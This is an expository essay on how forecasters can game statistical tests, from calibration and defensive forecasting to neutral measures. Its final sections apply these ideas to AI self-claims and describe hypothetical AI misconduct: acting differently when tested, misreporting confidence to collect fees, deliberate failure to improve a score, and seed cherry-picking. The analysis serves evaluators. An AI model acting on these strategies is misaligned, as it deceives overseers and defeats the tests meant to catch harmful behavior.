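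Some theories of subjective probability drop that axiom. A forecaster may then give a 10% probability to a black swan appearing late, however many white swans come first. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if the tester permits every such opinion, an ignorant forecaster can pass any truth-accepting test that rejects in finite time, even with unlimited data. But if she permits only opinions that would come to agree with compatible ones as data accumulate, a nonmanipulable test exists. So even the tests for "all" claims depend on a restriction, though most statisticians accept it.

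### Paying for forecasts

A tester who offers money does not need such a large difference between experts and guessers. *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) studies contracts that an informed expert will accept and an ignorant one will refuse. Without restrictions on claims, no contract achieves this, as the urn example showed. With restrictions, the paper finds tight conditions for success that depend on convexity. According to Pomatto's summary, a contract can separate informed experts from ignorant ones exactly when the set of possible distributions is not convex.

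The set of claims that put the first-day chance of rain below 25% or above 75% shows how contracts differ from tests. Suppose Alice pays Bob 1 if the weather he considers more likely occurs on the first day, and he pays her 2 if it doesn't. An informed Bob has more than a 75% chance of being right, so he expects to gain more than 0.25. An ignorant Bob can guarantee only a 50% chance of being right, because rain may be certain or impossible. His expected loss in the worst case is at least 0.5, so he refuses the contract if he judges it by its worst case.

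A test is useful only if experts nearly always pass and guessers can't be sure of passing. No finite test of this set can have a low error rate and also keep an ignorant forecaster from passing. The contract succeeds because Alice can choose stakes that are profitable with a 75% chance of being right but not with a 50% chance.

Babaioff and colleagues also argue that the experts whom Alice cannot screen may not be worth hiring. If she already puts the chance of rain at 50% and an expert who knows the true distribution confirms it, the expert's private knowledge does not change what she should do. A forecast below 25% or above 75% could change whether she takes an umbrella. They show that if the permitted set fails their conditions, an expert is not guaranteed to be valuable to her. Whitmeyer and Zhang relax a different assumption by having the expert start with only the best current beliefs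 about the possible distributions.

### Honest forecasters whom the rule excludes

A restriction may lead the tester to reject an honest expert before any data arrive. If each day's weather really is a fair coin flip, an expert who says so fails Olszewski and Sandroni's test at once. Announcing the nearest permitted claim does not help, because every permitted claim fails with probability at least 1 − ε when the weather is a fair coin, which is also why an ignorant forecaster fails the test.

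Every test built on a distant benchmark has this problem. No one is likely to pass under the benchmark distribution, whatever they know. To make the test work, the tester must allow only distributions that are almost completely different from the benchmark.

The rule that excludes evasive claims also excludes accurate statements of uncertainty, so honest forecasters with partial knowledge are especially likely to fail. Suppose a forecaster knows that a factory makes coins with every bias equally often, and that one of these coins will decide the weather. The correct claim is the mixture of all biases, which is the benchmark in the earlier example. If the tester permits only constant chances, this forecaster has to name a single bias and will pass no more than 8% of the time over 1,000 days.

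The tester's confidence in the restriction therefore matters as much as the test's error rate. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the true distribution lies outside the permitted set, and her test rejects permitted true claims 5% of the time. An honest expert has a 14.5% chance of rejection, mostly because of the restriction. More data can reduce the test's 5% error rate but not the 10% chance that the restriction excludes the truth.

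The tester can reduce the risk of turning away honest experts by permitting more claims, but only up to a point. Pomatto chooses one reference distribution and permits every claim at a distance of more than 1 − ε from it. A finite test with error rate ε works for the resulting set, and no larger testable set contains it. But each reference distribution gives a different set, so the tester still has to decide which honest experts to turn away.

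Stewart's test rejects only experts whom the tester hardly needs, because her own forecasts quickly approach the true chances. That justification doesn't generally apply to excluding forecasts near 50%. A tester who believes the chance of rain is 10% would learn a lot from an honest expert who put it at 50%, but under this exclusion she would have to reject that expert.

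## Requiring definite predictions or forbidding randomization

A tester who wants to stop forecasters from hedging might ask for deterministic forecasts, but "deterministic" can mean either definite or non-random. A forecast is definite if it names one course of events, such as rain on Monday and a dry Tuesday. A forecaster is non-random if the same past always leads it to the same forecast, which may be a probability. Someone who says "70%" every day is non-random but doesn't make definite forecasts, while someone who flips a coin each morning to choose between "rain" and "dry" makes definite forecasts at random.

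### Definite claims

Suppose the tester permits only claims that name the weather on each of m days, and accepts a claim if every day matches. However the guesser chooses its claim, its chances of matching the 2ᵐ possible histories add up to at most one, so on some history its chance is at most 2⁻ᵐ. Flipping a fair coin for each day gives this chance on every history. The chance is 1 in 1,024 for ten days and about one in a million for twenty. To do better, the guesser would need to announce a mixture, giving the coin's probabilities instead of the results of its flips, and the tester doesn't permit that.

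Honest experts often fail under this rule too. If the chance of rain is 70% on each of ten days, the best definite prediction is rain on all ten, which is right less than 3% of the time. To get ten days right with probability 95%, an expert has to be about 99.5% sure of each one. If the weather is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, the expert does no better than the guesser. Foster and Hart observe that weather forecasters no longer say "it will rain tomorrow". They give a chance of rain, which only a long record can prove wrong.

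Tolerating some errors makes the rule more practical. Suppose the tester asks for "rain" or "dry" on each of 100 days and requires 60 correct answers. An expert who faces chances of 70% or 30% and always names the likelier outcome passes about 99% of the time. As with the earlier ban on claims near 50%, the hard case is when the chance of rain is 50% every day, because honest experts and guessers then both pass only about 3% of the time.

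Requiring definite predictions helps less if the tester compares them with simple rules. Suppose she accepts anyone who is right nearly as often as the better of two rules, "always rain" and "always dry". A forecaster who doesn't randomize can be wrong every day, even though the better rule is right at least half the time. Randomizing lets a forecaster guarantee doing nearly as well as the better rule over a long run. Vovk (2018), in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, proves a general version, in which the forecaster competes with every rule whose odds vary continuously with the day's data.

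### The contrarian

A forecaster who may state probabilities but not randomize can be made to fail by outcomes that contradict each forecast. In an example that Oakes and Dawid published in 1985, it rains exactly when the day's forecast is below 50%. Rain always follows a forecast of 40%, so the error is 60 percentage points. Days with a forecast of 50% or 80% are always dry, so the errors are 50 and 80 points. Since every forecast is off by at least 50 points, the calibration score never falls below 0.5.

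The tester can detect this by sorting the days into just two groups, those with forecasts below 50% and the rest, as in V'yugin's *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008). Every day with a forecast below 50% is wet, and every other day is dry.

This can happen even when the weather doesn't react to the forecasts. Anyone with a copy of a non-random procedure can run it in advance, respond to each forecast as the contrarian would, and write down the resulting sequence. If the forecaster always says 50%, every day in the sequence is dry. If the forecaster starts at 50% and then announces the frequency of rain so far, dry and wet days alternate.

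Randomizing near 50% almost eliminates the error. Suppose a forecaster uses the ledger procedure for calibration and has settled into drawing 45% or 55% each day. A contrarian who knows the odds of each draw but not its result does best by making the day dry when 55% is likelier, and wet otherwise. This pushes the odds toward even, and in the long run it rains on about half the days. Because the weather cannot depend on the draw, it rains on about half of the 45% days and half of the 55% days. Each forecast is off by 5 points, so the score is 0.05 instead of 0.5 or more.

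This contrarian also prevents the score from falling any further. Let q be the probability that the forecaster says 55%. On each day, add the outcome minus the forecast to a running total for whichever forecast the forecaster drew. On average, the total for 45% minus the total for 55% changes by

$$\begin{aligned}\text{rain }(q\le\tfrac12):&\quad (1-q)(0.55)-q(0.45)=0.55-q\ \ge\ 0.05,\\ \text{dry }(q>\tfrac12):&\quad -(1-q)(0.45)+q(0.55)=q-0.45\ >\ 0.05.\end{aligned}$$

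The gap between the totals therefore grows by at least 0.05 a day, so in the long run at least one total has a size of 0.025 per day or more. V'yugin proves more generally that if the possible forecasts stay at least Δ apart, the weather can keep one of these errors at 0.25Δ or more. For the score to approach zero, the forecaster has to choose between closer and closer numbers.

### Keeping the draw hidden

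The contrarian in the last example knew the forecaster's method, its past forecasts and the odds for the day's draw, but not the result of the draw. If the contrarian had seen the forecaster draw 45%, it would have made the day rainy, and every forecast would again have missed by at least 50 points. V'yugin describes a game by Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer that has the necessary order of moves. The tester announces how she will judge the day's forecast, the forecaster announces its odds for the draw, the weather happens, and then a random-number generator draws the forecast.

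A forecast can help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella only if they see it before it rains. A forecaster that randomizes can safely publish the forecast it drew beforehand if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as with the weather. But if the outcome depends on people who read the forecast, as with a bank run, publishing it beforehand removes the protection that randomizing gave.

Even an expert who knows a contrarian's rule perfectly cannot announce a correct probability of rain if the contrarian sees the forecast before choosing the outcome. Any forecast below 50% makes rain certain, and any other forecast makes it impossible. A tester who arranged outcomes this way would reject everyone, so failing the test is not a sign of ignorance.

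### Tests that respond continuously to the forecast

The contrarian's success depends on a jump at 50%. To see why, suppose the tester judges forecasts by betting against them. After hearing the forecast p, she buys S(p) tickets at a price of p each, and every ticket pays 1 if it rains. A negative S(p) means that she sells tickets. With y equal to 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, she gains

$$S(p)\,(y-p).$$

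If p is the true chance of rain, she gains nothing on average. If she starts with a capital of 1, never risks going into debt, and rejects the forecaster when her capital reaches 20, she rejects an honest expert with probability at most 5%.

Now suppose she has to disclose the function S before the forecast, and that S has no jumps. The forecaster can stop her from gaining anything, without randomizing:

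1. If S(1) is zero or positive, it announces 100%. She is buying tickets at a price of 1, so she cannot gain.
2. If S(0) is zero or negative, it announces 0%. She is selling tickets for nothing.
3. Otherwise, she buys at a price of 0 and sells at a price of 1. Somewhere in between she must do neither, and the forecaster announces that price.

Suppose the tester privately thinks the chance of rain is 62% and discloses that she will buy 10 × (0.62 − p) tickets if the forecaster announces probability p. The forecaster then says 62%, because her disclosed bet reveals that number.

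This method, called defensive forecasting, goes back to 2005 work by Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer. Perdomo and Recht (2025) survey it in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* and find the required price by binary search, halving the range of candidates at each step. They stress that the outcomes may be arbitrary, even chosen by someone who already knows the forecast.

The contrarian's test corresponds to a function S with a jump at 50%. The tester buys one ticket if the forecast is below 50% and sells one otherwise. She gains 0.51 if the forecast is 49% and it rains, and 0.50 if the forecast is 50% and it stays dry. She always trades, so no single forecast protects the forecaster in both kinds of weather. But if the forecaster flips a fair coin to choose between 49.99% and 50.01%, she is equally likely to buy or sell, and her average gain is only 0.0001 whether or not it rains.

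Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, explains randomization as a way of smoothing such a test. Smoothing replaces the jump with a ramp that goes from buying one ticket at 49.99% to selling one at 50.01%. The tester bets nothing at 50%, so 50% is the safe forecast against the smoothed test. The forecaster then randomizes, announcing 49.99% or 50.01% with equal probability. Vovk shows that the same construction works for any number of outcomes, that the forecasts being drawn from can be as close together as desired, and that the forecaster never needs more of them than there are outcomes. If the tester still becomes rich, someone betting against the random-number generator would have become about as rich, so the failure is due to the generator.

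To pass a test of its whole record, the forecaster has to keep errors from accumulating. Let R be the sum of all past errors y − p. After one more day, its square is

$$(R+y-p)^2=R^2+2R\,(y-p)+(y-p)^2.$$

If the forecaster picks p so that the middle term is never positive, R² grows by at most 1 a day. After T days, R is at most √T, and the average error is at most 1/√T. For the test that compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain, Perdomo and Recht show that this recipe amounts to forecasting 100% if it rained the day before and 0% if it didn't. The forecasts are then the outcomes shifted by one day, with only the last outcome left out, so the two averages differ by at most 1/T.

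To pass richer tests, the forecaster must weight each past error by how close that forecast was to the one it is considering. Suppose it rained on five of the ten days when it forecast 30%, two more than expected, and on four of the ten days when it forecast 60%, two fewer than expected. If the weight depends only on distance, the errors cancel at 45%, which is equally far from both forecasts, so the forecaster says 45%, even if it has never used that number.

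Some tests are so weak that a forecaster can pass them without looking at the data. Suppose a forecaster must state a river level each day, and the river should stay below the stated level on 90% of days. The forecaster can pass by naming an absurdly high level on nine days out of ten and a level below the riverbed on the tenth. Perdomo and Recht describe this trick for any target percentage and conclude that such measures are too easy to game.

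### Neutral measures

The computer scientist Leonid Levin found the general form of this argument in 1976, for a forecaster who announces a whole claim at once. Levin's test assigns a score t(ω, P) of zero or more to each history ω and claim P, rather than accepting or rejecting the claim. A high score is evidence against the claim. If P is true, the average score must be at most 1, so the probability of a score of 20 or more is at most 5%. The score must also not jump upward in the limit, so if a sequence of claims approaches P and all of them score at most 1 on some history, P also scores at most 1 on that history.

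Under these conditions, some claim scores at most 1 on every history. A forecaster who announces it can never fail, and doesn't need to randomize. Vovk proves this with Ky Fan's minimax theorem. An older proof uses colors, and works as follows for two days of weather, where the claims form a solid pyramid with one corner for each history:

1. For any claim, the average score is at most 1, so at least one history that the claim considers possible scores at most 1. Give the claim that history's color.
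2. Cut the pyramid into many small pyramids. Sperner's lemma, a result about colorings of this kind, guarantees that at least one small pyramid has four corners of four different colors.
3. Repeat with smaller and smaller pieces. The four-colored pyramids close in on a single claim.
4. Close to that claim, there are claims that score at most 1 on each of the four histories. Since the score cannot jump upward in the limit, the claim itself scores at most 1 on all four.

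The earlier two-day test, which struck out the history that a claim made least likely, does not meet Levin's conditions. If the struck-out history scores 4 and the others score zero, the average score under the claim is four times its lowest probability, and so at most 1. But the tester broke ties by striking out the first history on her list, so the claim that all four are equally likely scores 4 on that history, although many claims arbitrarily close to it score zero there. If she struck out nothing when there was a tie, this jump would disappear and a forecaster could always pass by giving each history a probability of 25%, so the four-sided die was needed only because of her rule for ties.

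The swan test has a similar jump at the claim that every swan is white, so it can defeat every forecaster without contradicting Levin.

Levin also considered a universal test, which is at least as strict, up to a constant factor, as every test in a broad class that programs can approximate. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) calls a claim neutral if every sequence of outcomes counts as random with respect to it. Levin's theorem implies that neutral claims exist. *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (2026) proves the same result in a newer framework, in which every test has some claim that passes it.

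No program can compute a neutral claim. If one could, a second program could act as the contrarian by using the claim to pick the less likely outcome each day, as in Fortnow and Vohra's test for forecasters with a time limit. A test could then reject the claim on the resulting sequence.

Levin's theorem also needs the possible outcomes to form a compact set. *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space* proves that no neutral claim exists when the outcome can be any whole number. For example, a forecaster might have to predict how many dry days will pass before the next rain. Every claim gives a very low probability to all numbers beyond some point, so a large enough number refutes it. A neutral claim does exist if the possible outcomes also include an infinite wait, as the limit of longer and longer waits.

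Forecasting one day at a time avoids most of the difficulty. Vovk credits Takemura with a daily version of Levin's result, in which the tester discloses each day's bet in advance and the forecaster keeps the tester's capital from ever rising. For a wide class of problems, if a program can carry out the tester's betting strategy, a program can also compute the forecasts that defeat it.

### Smooth calibration

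A tiny change in the forecasts can change the ordinary calibration score a lot, because the score treats forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% as unrelated. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, give an example with 300 days. It rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% (5%) and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99% (80%), so the ordinary score is about 0.33. Yet it rained on exactly 30% of all the days, and every forecast was within 0.01 percentage points of 30%.

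Smooth calibration pools nearby forecasts before comparing them with the frequency of rain. One way to do this is to give each forecast c′ a weight in the group around c of

$$\Lambda(c',c)=\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{|c'-c|}{\delta}\right).$$

If δ is one percentage point, then in the group centered on 30.01%, a forecast of 29.99% gets 98% as much weight as a forecast of 30.01%, and a forecast of 32% gets none.

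A forecaster can satisfy this measure against the contrarian by giving a 50.01% chance of rain on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then rains only on even days, which is half the time, and every forecast is close to 50%. The ordinary score is still slightly above 0.5. Foster and Hart prove that a non-random procedure can guarantee a smooth score as low as desired against any weather, including weather that reacts to the published forecast. It needs to remember only a fixed number of recent days and can choose its forecasts from a finite list.

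The guarantee takes longer to achieve if the tester pools less. In Perdomo and Recht's version, making the weighting window ten times narrower requires about ten times as many days for the same bound on the error. They also show how to return to ordinary calibration by randomly rounding the forecasts of the smooth procedure, which is itself deterministic. If that procedure gives 89% and the permitted forecasts are multiples of 5%, the forecaster says 90% with probability 80% and 85% with probability 20%, which keeps the average forecast at 89%.

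Outcomes that react to forecasts are less of a problem when they react gradually. Suppose the share of a city's roads that jam tomorrow is 0.9 − 0.6p, where p is the share in the published forecast, because drivers stay home when they expect jams. Only a forecast of 56.25% comes true. Foster and Hart show that when outcomes follow a continuous rule like this, a smoothly calibrated forecaster must, most of the time, make a forecast close to a self-fulfilling one. The contrarian's rule has no self-fulfilling forecast, because it jumps from certain rain to certain dry weather at 50%.

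Finding these points can be hard. Randomized calibration requires solving minimax problems, for which fast methods exist. Foster and Hart explain that the non-random versions are as hard as finding fixed points in general, which researchers believe cannot be done fast. With only two outcomes, though, a binary search is enough.

Smoothly calibrated forecasts can also lead to bad decisions when people act on a sharp threshold. Suppose a traveler carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50%. Against the contrarian, the forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99% lead the traveler to carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. Always carrying it would have been right half the time. The traveler can do as well by flipping a coin when the forecast is close to 50%, provided the weather doesn't react to the coin, but then the traveler has to randomize because the forecaster isn't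 allowed to.

### Which tests regain power

The table shows whether an ignorant forecaster can guarantee a good result on every possible history. For the two-day tests, a good result means a 75% chance of passing, the same chance the tests guarantee an honest expert.

| Test | Never randomizes | Draw stays hidden until the outcome | Outcome can react to the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 definite predictions correct | No | No | No |
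| Nearly as many correct as "always rain" or "always dry" | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary calibration | No | Yes | No |
| Smooth calibration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-day test that strikes out one history in a tie | No | Yes | No |
| Two-day test that strikes out nothing in a tie | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tester who requires definite predictions must also demand more accuracy than guessing can achieve, or a system can still pass by randomizing. Forbidding randomization helps the tester only in tests whose results can jump when the forecast changes slightly, such as ordinary calibration tests.

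The benefit from definite predictions does not depend on whether the weather reacts to forecasts. If a fair coin determined each day's weather, the weather would not react to forecasts, and anyone guessing it would still have only a 3% chance of getting at least 60 of 100 days right.

Forbidding randomization helps much less if the weather does not react to the forecasts. Each non-random forecaster still fails the calibration test on some sequence of weather, but the sequence depends on the forecaster, and nothing makes ordinary weather follow it. No single random process makes all non-random forecasters fail the test either, because one of them announces that process's true chances every day.

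A forecaster can also comply with the ban and keep most of the advantage of randomizing. Suppose a randomizing procedure passes with probability 95% on every history. Its programmer picks a seed for the random-number generator once and writes it into the code, so the same past always leads to the same forecast. If the weather does not depend on the seed, the average risk of failure over all possible seeds is at most 5%, so at least half of the seeds have a risk of at most 10%. A tester who reads the code could find a sequence that defeats the program, but she cannot make the weather follow it.

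Weather can be hard to predict even when it doesn't depend on the forecasts. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) describes a random process that, with probability close to one, produces a single sequence on which a very broad class of computable forecasters all fail, even if they randomize. The failure appears on a particular subsequence of the days. A forecaster who uses the ledger procedure would still have a low calibration score over the whole record, so a tester would have to know which days to check.

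## Committing an AI system to claims about its own behavior

An AI system that forecasts the weather or an election usually has no influence on the outcome, so the theorems apply to it directly. But when a system forecasts its own behavior, it controls both the claim and the data.

Suppose a coding assistant announces that it will write a security hole into every tenth program, and then does so. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is zero, the best possible, even though it hasn't randomized. An assistant that promises secure code every time and keeps its word gets the same score, because the test measures whether an assistant does what it said it would do, not whether its conduct is good.

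The claim is still useful if data can refute it. The tester can read it before the assistant does any work and reject an assistant that admits to causing harm. A harmful assistant then has to admit the harm, stop causing it, or violate its claim and risk detection. The claim has to cover real use as well as tests, because a system that recognizes tests could otherwise comply only during them.

This reasoning assumes that the system can foresee and control what it does. If it can't, its claims about itself are like weather forecasts, and randomizing them could again let it pass the test without knowing what it will do.

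### Three claims about one harmful action

The assistant could claim that it never writes security holes, that it writes them at a rate of 1 in 1,000 programs, or that it writes them in at most 1 in 1,000. Suppose the tester checks 10,000 programs, recognizes every hole, and wants to reject a true claim at most 5% of the time. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, she will find about 10 holes on average, and between 4 and 17 about 97.5% of the time. The last four columns show how often each claim passes at different true rates.

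| Claim | Number of holes that refutes it | No holes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 or more | 100% | 37% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| At a rate of 1 in 1,000 | 3 or fewer, 18 or more | 0% | 2% | 98% | 30% |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 16 or more | 100% | 100% | 95% | 16% |

Requiring an assistant to match its claimed rate exactly is a poor test, because one that behaves better than it claimed would have to write some security holes to pass. But an unexpectedly clean record can suggest that the assistant behaves differently in tests. If the developer has measured a rate of one hole per 1,000 programs in real use, the chance of finding none in 10,000 comparable test programs is about 1 in 22,000.

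The claim that an assistant never does something is the easiest to refute, because one counterexample is enough, but few developers can honestly make it. Even an assistant that very rarely breaks the claim will often fail a test with many trials. The claim suits actions that the developer can block outright, such as using a tool that the assistant doesn't have.

For most other harmful actions, the tester should demand a claim of the form "at most". She should set the ceiling herself, because almost no record would refute a claim of "at most half". She should also decide how many programs to check. If she checks only 100, she needs two holes to refute "at most 1 in 1,000", and an assistant that writes holes ten times as often as it claimed will pass 74% of the time. Failing to refute the claim also does not confirm it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, she needs the 2,995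 clean trials calculated earlier.

The wording also has to exclude the single draw described earlier, which decides the assistant's behavior on many programs at once. An assistant that decided at the start of each project, with probability 1 in 1,000, to put a hole in every program would have an average rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, so it would satisfy a claim about the average. The tester should therefore ask for a claim that the chance of a hole in each program is at most 1 in 1,000, whatever happened on the earlier ones. The cutoff of 16 holes still rejects a true claim less than 5% of the time.

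### Whether models can predict their own behavior

An early experiment suggested that language models have information about themselves that other models can't easily learn. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict features of their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the answer's second character or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then ran each prompt separately to see what the model did.

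Without training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama with only 31.8% accuracy. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, also worse than GPT-4o predicted itself, and more training data didn't close the gap between predicting oneself and predicting another model.

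The advantage disappeared when the task was to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway the model's answer, a question closer to safety. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. The trained models also did no better than simple guessing at predicting features of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

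*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' judgments about sentences, such as whether they were grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did, and it calls the overall evidence on introspection mixed.

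In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that, without special training, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a particular word among the first ten of a response and predicting a choice in an ethical dilemma. For the dilemmas, the researchers recorded the choices a model made after reasoning, then asked it to predict those choices without reasoning. GPT-5.2 came closer to its reasoned choices when it predicted them than when it answered the dilemmas without reasoning.

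A claim such as "at most 1 in 1,000" is about a rate across many situations, which is harder to predict than one short answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested predictions of such rates for 12 models on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pushback in each of many exam subjects, then checked whether the model could predict the subjects in which it did so most. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

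| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, with its measured record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, with the exact questions, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

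Models' predictions about themselves were thus no more accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general, and much less accurate than predictions based on how other models behaved. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates models predicted from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject, though it sometimes did. The largest models were not clearly better at predicting their own behavior.

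Blandfort and Pawar could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, and some of the models may have recognized that they were being evaluated. But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which used different methods, also found little self-knowledge. It compared models' descriptions of their own traits with ratings of their behavior. Human raters and judge models largely agreed on which models were guarded (a correlation of 0.63), but the models' descriptions of their own guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings.

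Blandfort and Pawar suggest why the two kinds of result differ. A model computes a short answer in a single pass through its network, so training can connect a self-report to that computation, but no single pass contains the model's rate of misconduct across thousands of situations.

A tester should therefore get the claim from the developer's measurements, not from the model's description of itself. Training the model to report those measurements also changes its behavior. When Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, the trained models' reports partly described how they had behaved before the training. A developer who trains a model this way has to measure the rates again afterward.

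### Whether models can act at a stated rate

A system that promises to do something at an exact rate can keep the promise by randomizing only if it can produce that rate reliably. Foster's experiments, described earlier, found that language models usually need a random-number tool for this. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) reports the same weakness in 11 models that were asked for random draws from 15 distributions. When each draw came from a separate request, 10 of the models failed the statistical checks for every distribution.

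Models can often describe a probability distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that GPT-4o correctly described a distribution with 70% A and 30% B, but answered A in all 200 calls when asked to draw from it. In the three model families they compared, training to follow instructions made the problem worse. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also describes models that can state a probability but not produce outputs that match it.

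*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can weaken security. On each request, a model had to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, while an attacker who had learned its habits attacked the server it inspected least. Picking the servers with equal probability would have limited the attacker to a 75% success rate, but against three Gemini models, the attacker would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

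Training or prompting can reduce the error. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) used training to reduce it by a median factor of two to four across 12 models, though some became worse at arithmetic. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) came close to the accuracy of a random-number generator by changing only the prompt. Rare events remain difficult. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested a small model on simulating a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8% before training and 4.1% after, which is still about eight times the correct value.

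So a system that sincerely promised a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 might miss it badly, which is another reason to ask for a maximum rate instead. But a tester shouldn't count on this weakness to stop a strategic system, because training, prompts or a tool can reduce it. A system can also misbehave rarely without drawing random numbers, by responding to a rare feature of the prompt.

### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

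Developers can make a language model's responses more repeatable by lowering a setting called temperature. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. A lower temperature makes the draw favor the highest scores more strongly. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

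The other way is to fix the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so someone else can exactly reproduce the model's random-looking choices.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that neither setting guarantees identical responses. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the remaining variation to how servers group requests. Group size changes with demand and can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because computers round, the order can change the sum. For example, many programs calculate (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 as 0.6000000000000001 but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. If two tokens have almost equal scores, such a difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the response may then change too.

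Engineers can prevent this by making the calculation independent of the group, but doing so slows the system. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained 1,000 identical runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version that has an average slowdown of about 34% and lets users set a seed for each request. In *CoRun* (2026), three models each gave the same short outputs to 32 prompts at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed, whether each prompt ran alone or in a group of 32.

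An AI agent's run is harder to repeat when the agent uses tools. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) notes that fixing the seed does not keep a web page or a database from changing between runs. To repeat the run, a tester also has to record what the agent read and what its tools returned.

Repeatable runs help the tester investigate a failure and show it to others. If the assistant writes code with a security hole, she can reproduce the failure and check whether a later version fixes it. But running the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed gives her only one trial. A fixed seed also doesn't show how the system responds to prompts she hasn't tried, such as those that show signs of real use.

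She can still estimate how common harmful responses are by drawing new prompts at random from real use. If the system always gives the same response to a given prompt, "at most 1 in 1,000" becomes a claim about the share of prompts that produce harmful responses.

The tester should also choose the seeds herself, after the developer has submitted the system. Suppose an assistant leaves holes in 1% of programs, and the test has 100 tasks. With a random seed, the assistant has a 37% chance of a clean record. A developer who tries ten seeds in advance has a 99% chance of finding at least one that gives a clean record, and could submit the assistant with that seed.

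### Reports that serve the system's interests

Even a system that knows how it will perform may have reason to misreport it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who decides whether to give a task to an AI agent or do it herself. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. It earns a fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. The user doesn't know how capable the agent is or whether it is honest, and she sees how well it performs only if she delegates.

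Suppose success is worth 10 to the user, doing the task herself costs 4, and the fee for delegating it is 1. If she does the task herself, she is sure to gain 6. If she delegates it, she gains on average 10 times the chance of success, minus 1. She should therefore delegate only if the chance of success is above 70%.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-period version of this game. If the user expected every report to be honest, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after reporting high confidence. An agent with a poor chance of success could then claim high confidence, collect the fee, and keep its reputation.

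They also put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. By their calculation, such reporting would eliminate 68% of what the user and the agent could gain from delegation. The experiment shows that the model responds to these incentives when given them, but not that ordinary models have them.

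The result also depends on assumptions that a tester can change. She can run the task regardless of what the agent reports, so that a low report doesn't hide its performance. She can also keep a long record and base rewards on outcomes. If the agent can influence the outcome, she has to reward success as well as accurate reports. Otherwise, an agent with a 50% chance of success would get a Brier score of 0.25 by honestly reporting 50%, but a perfect score of zero by reporting 0% and failing on purpose.

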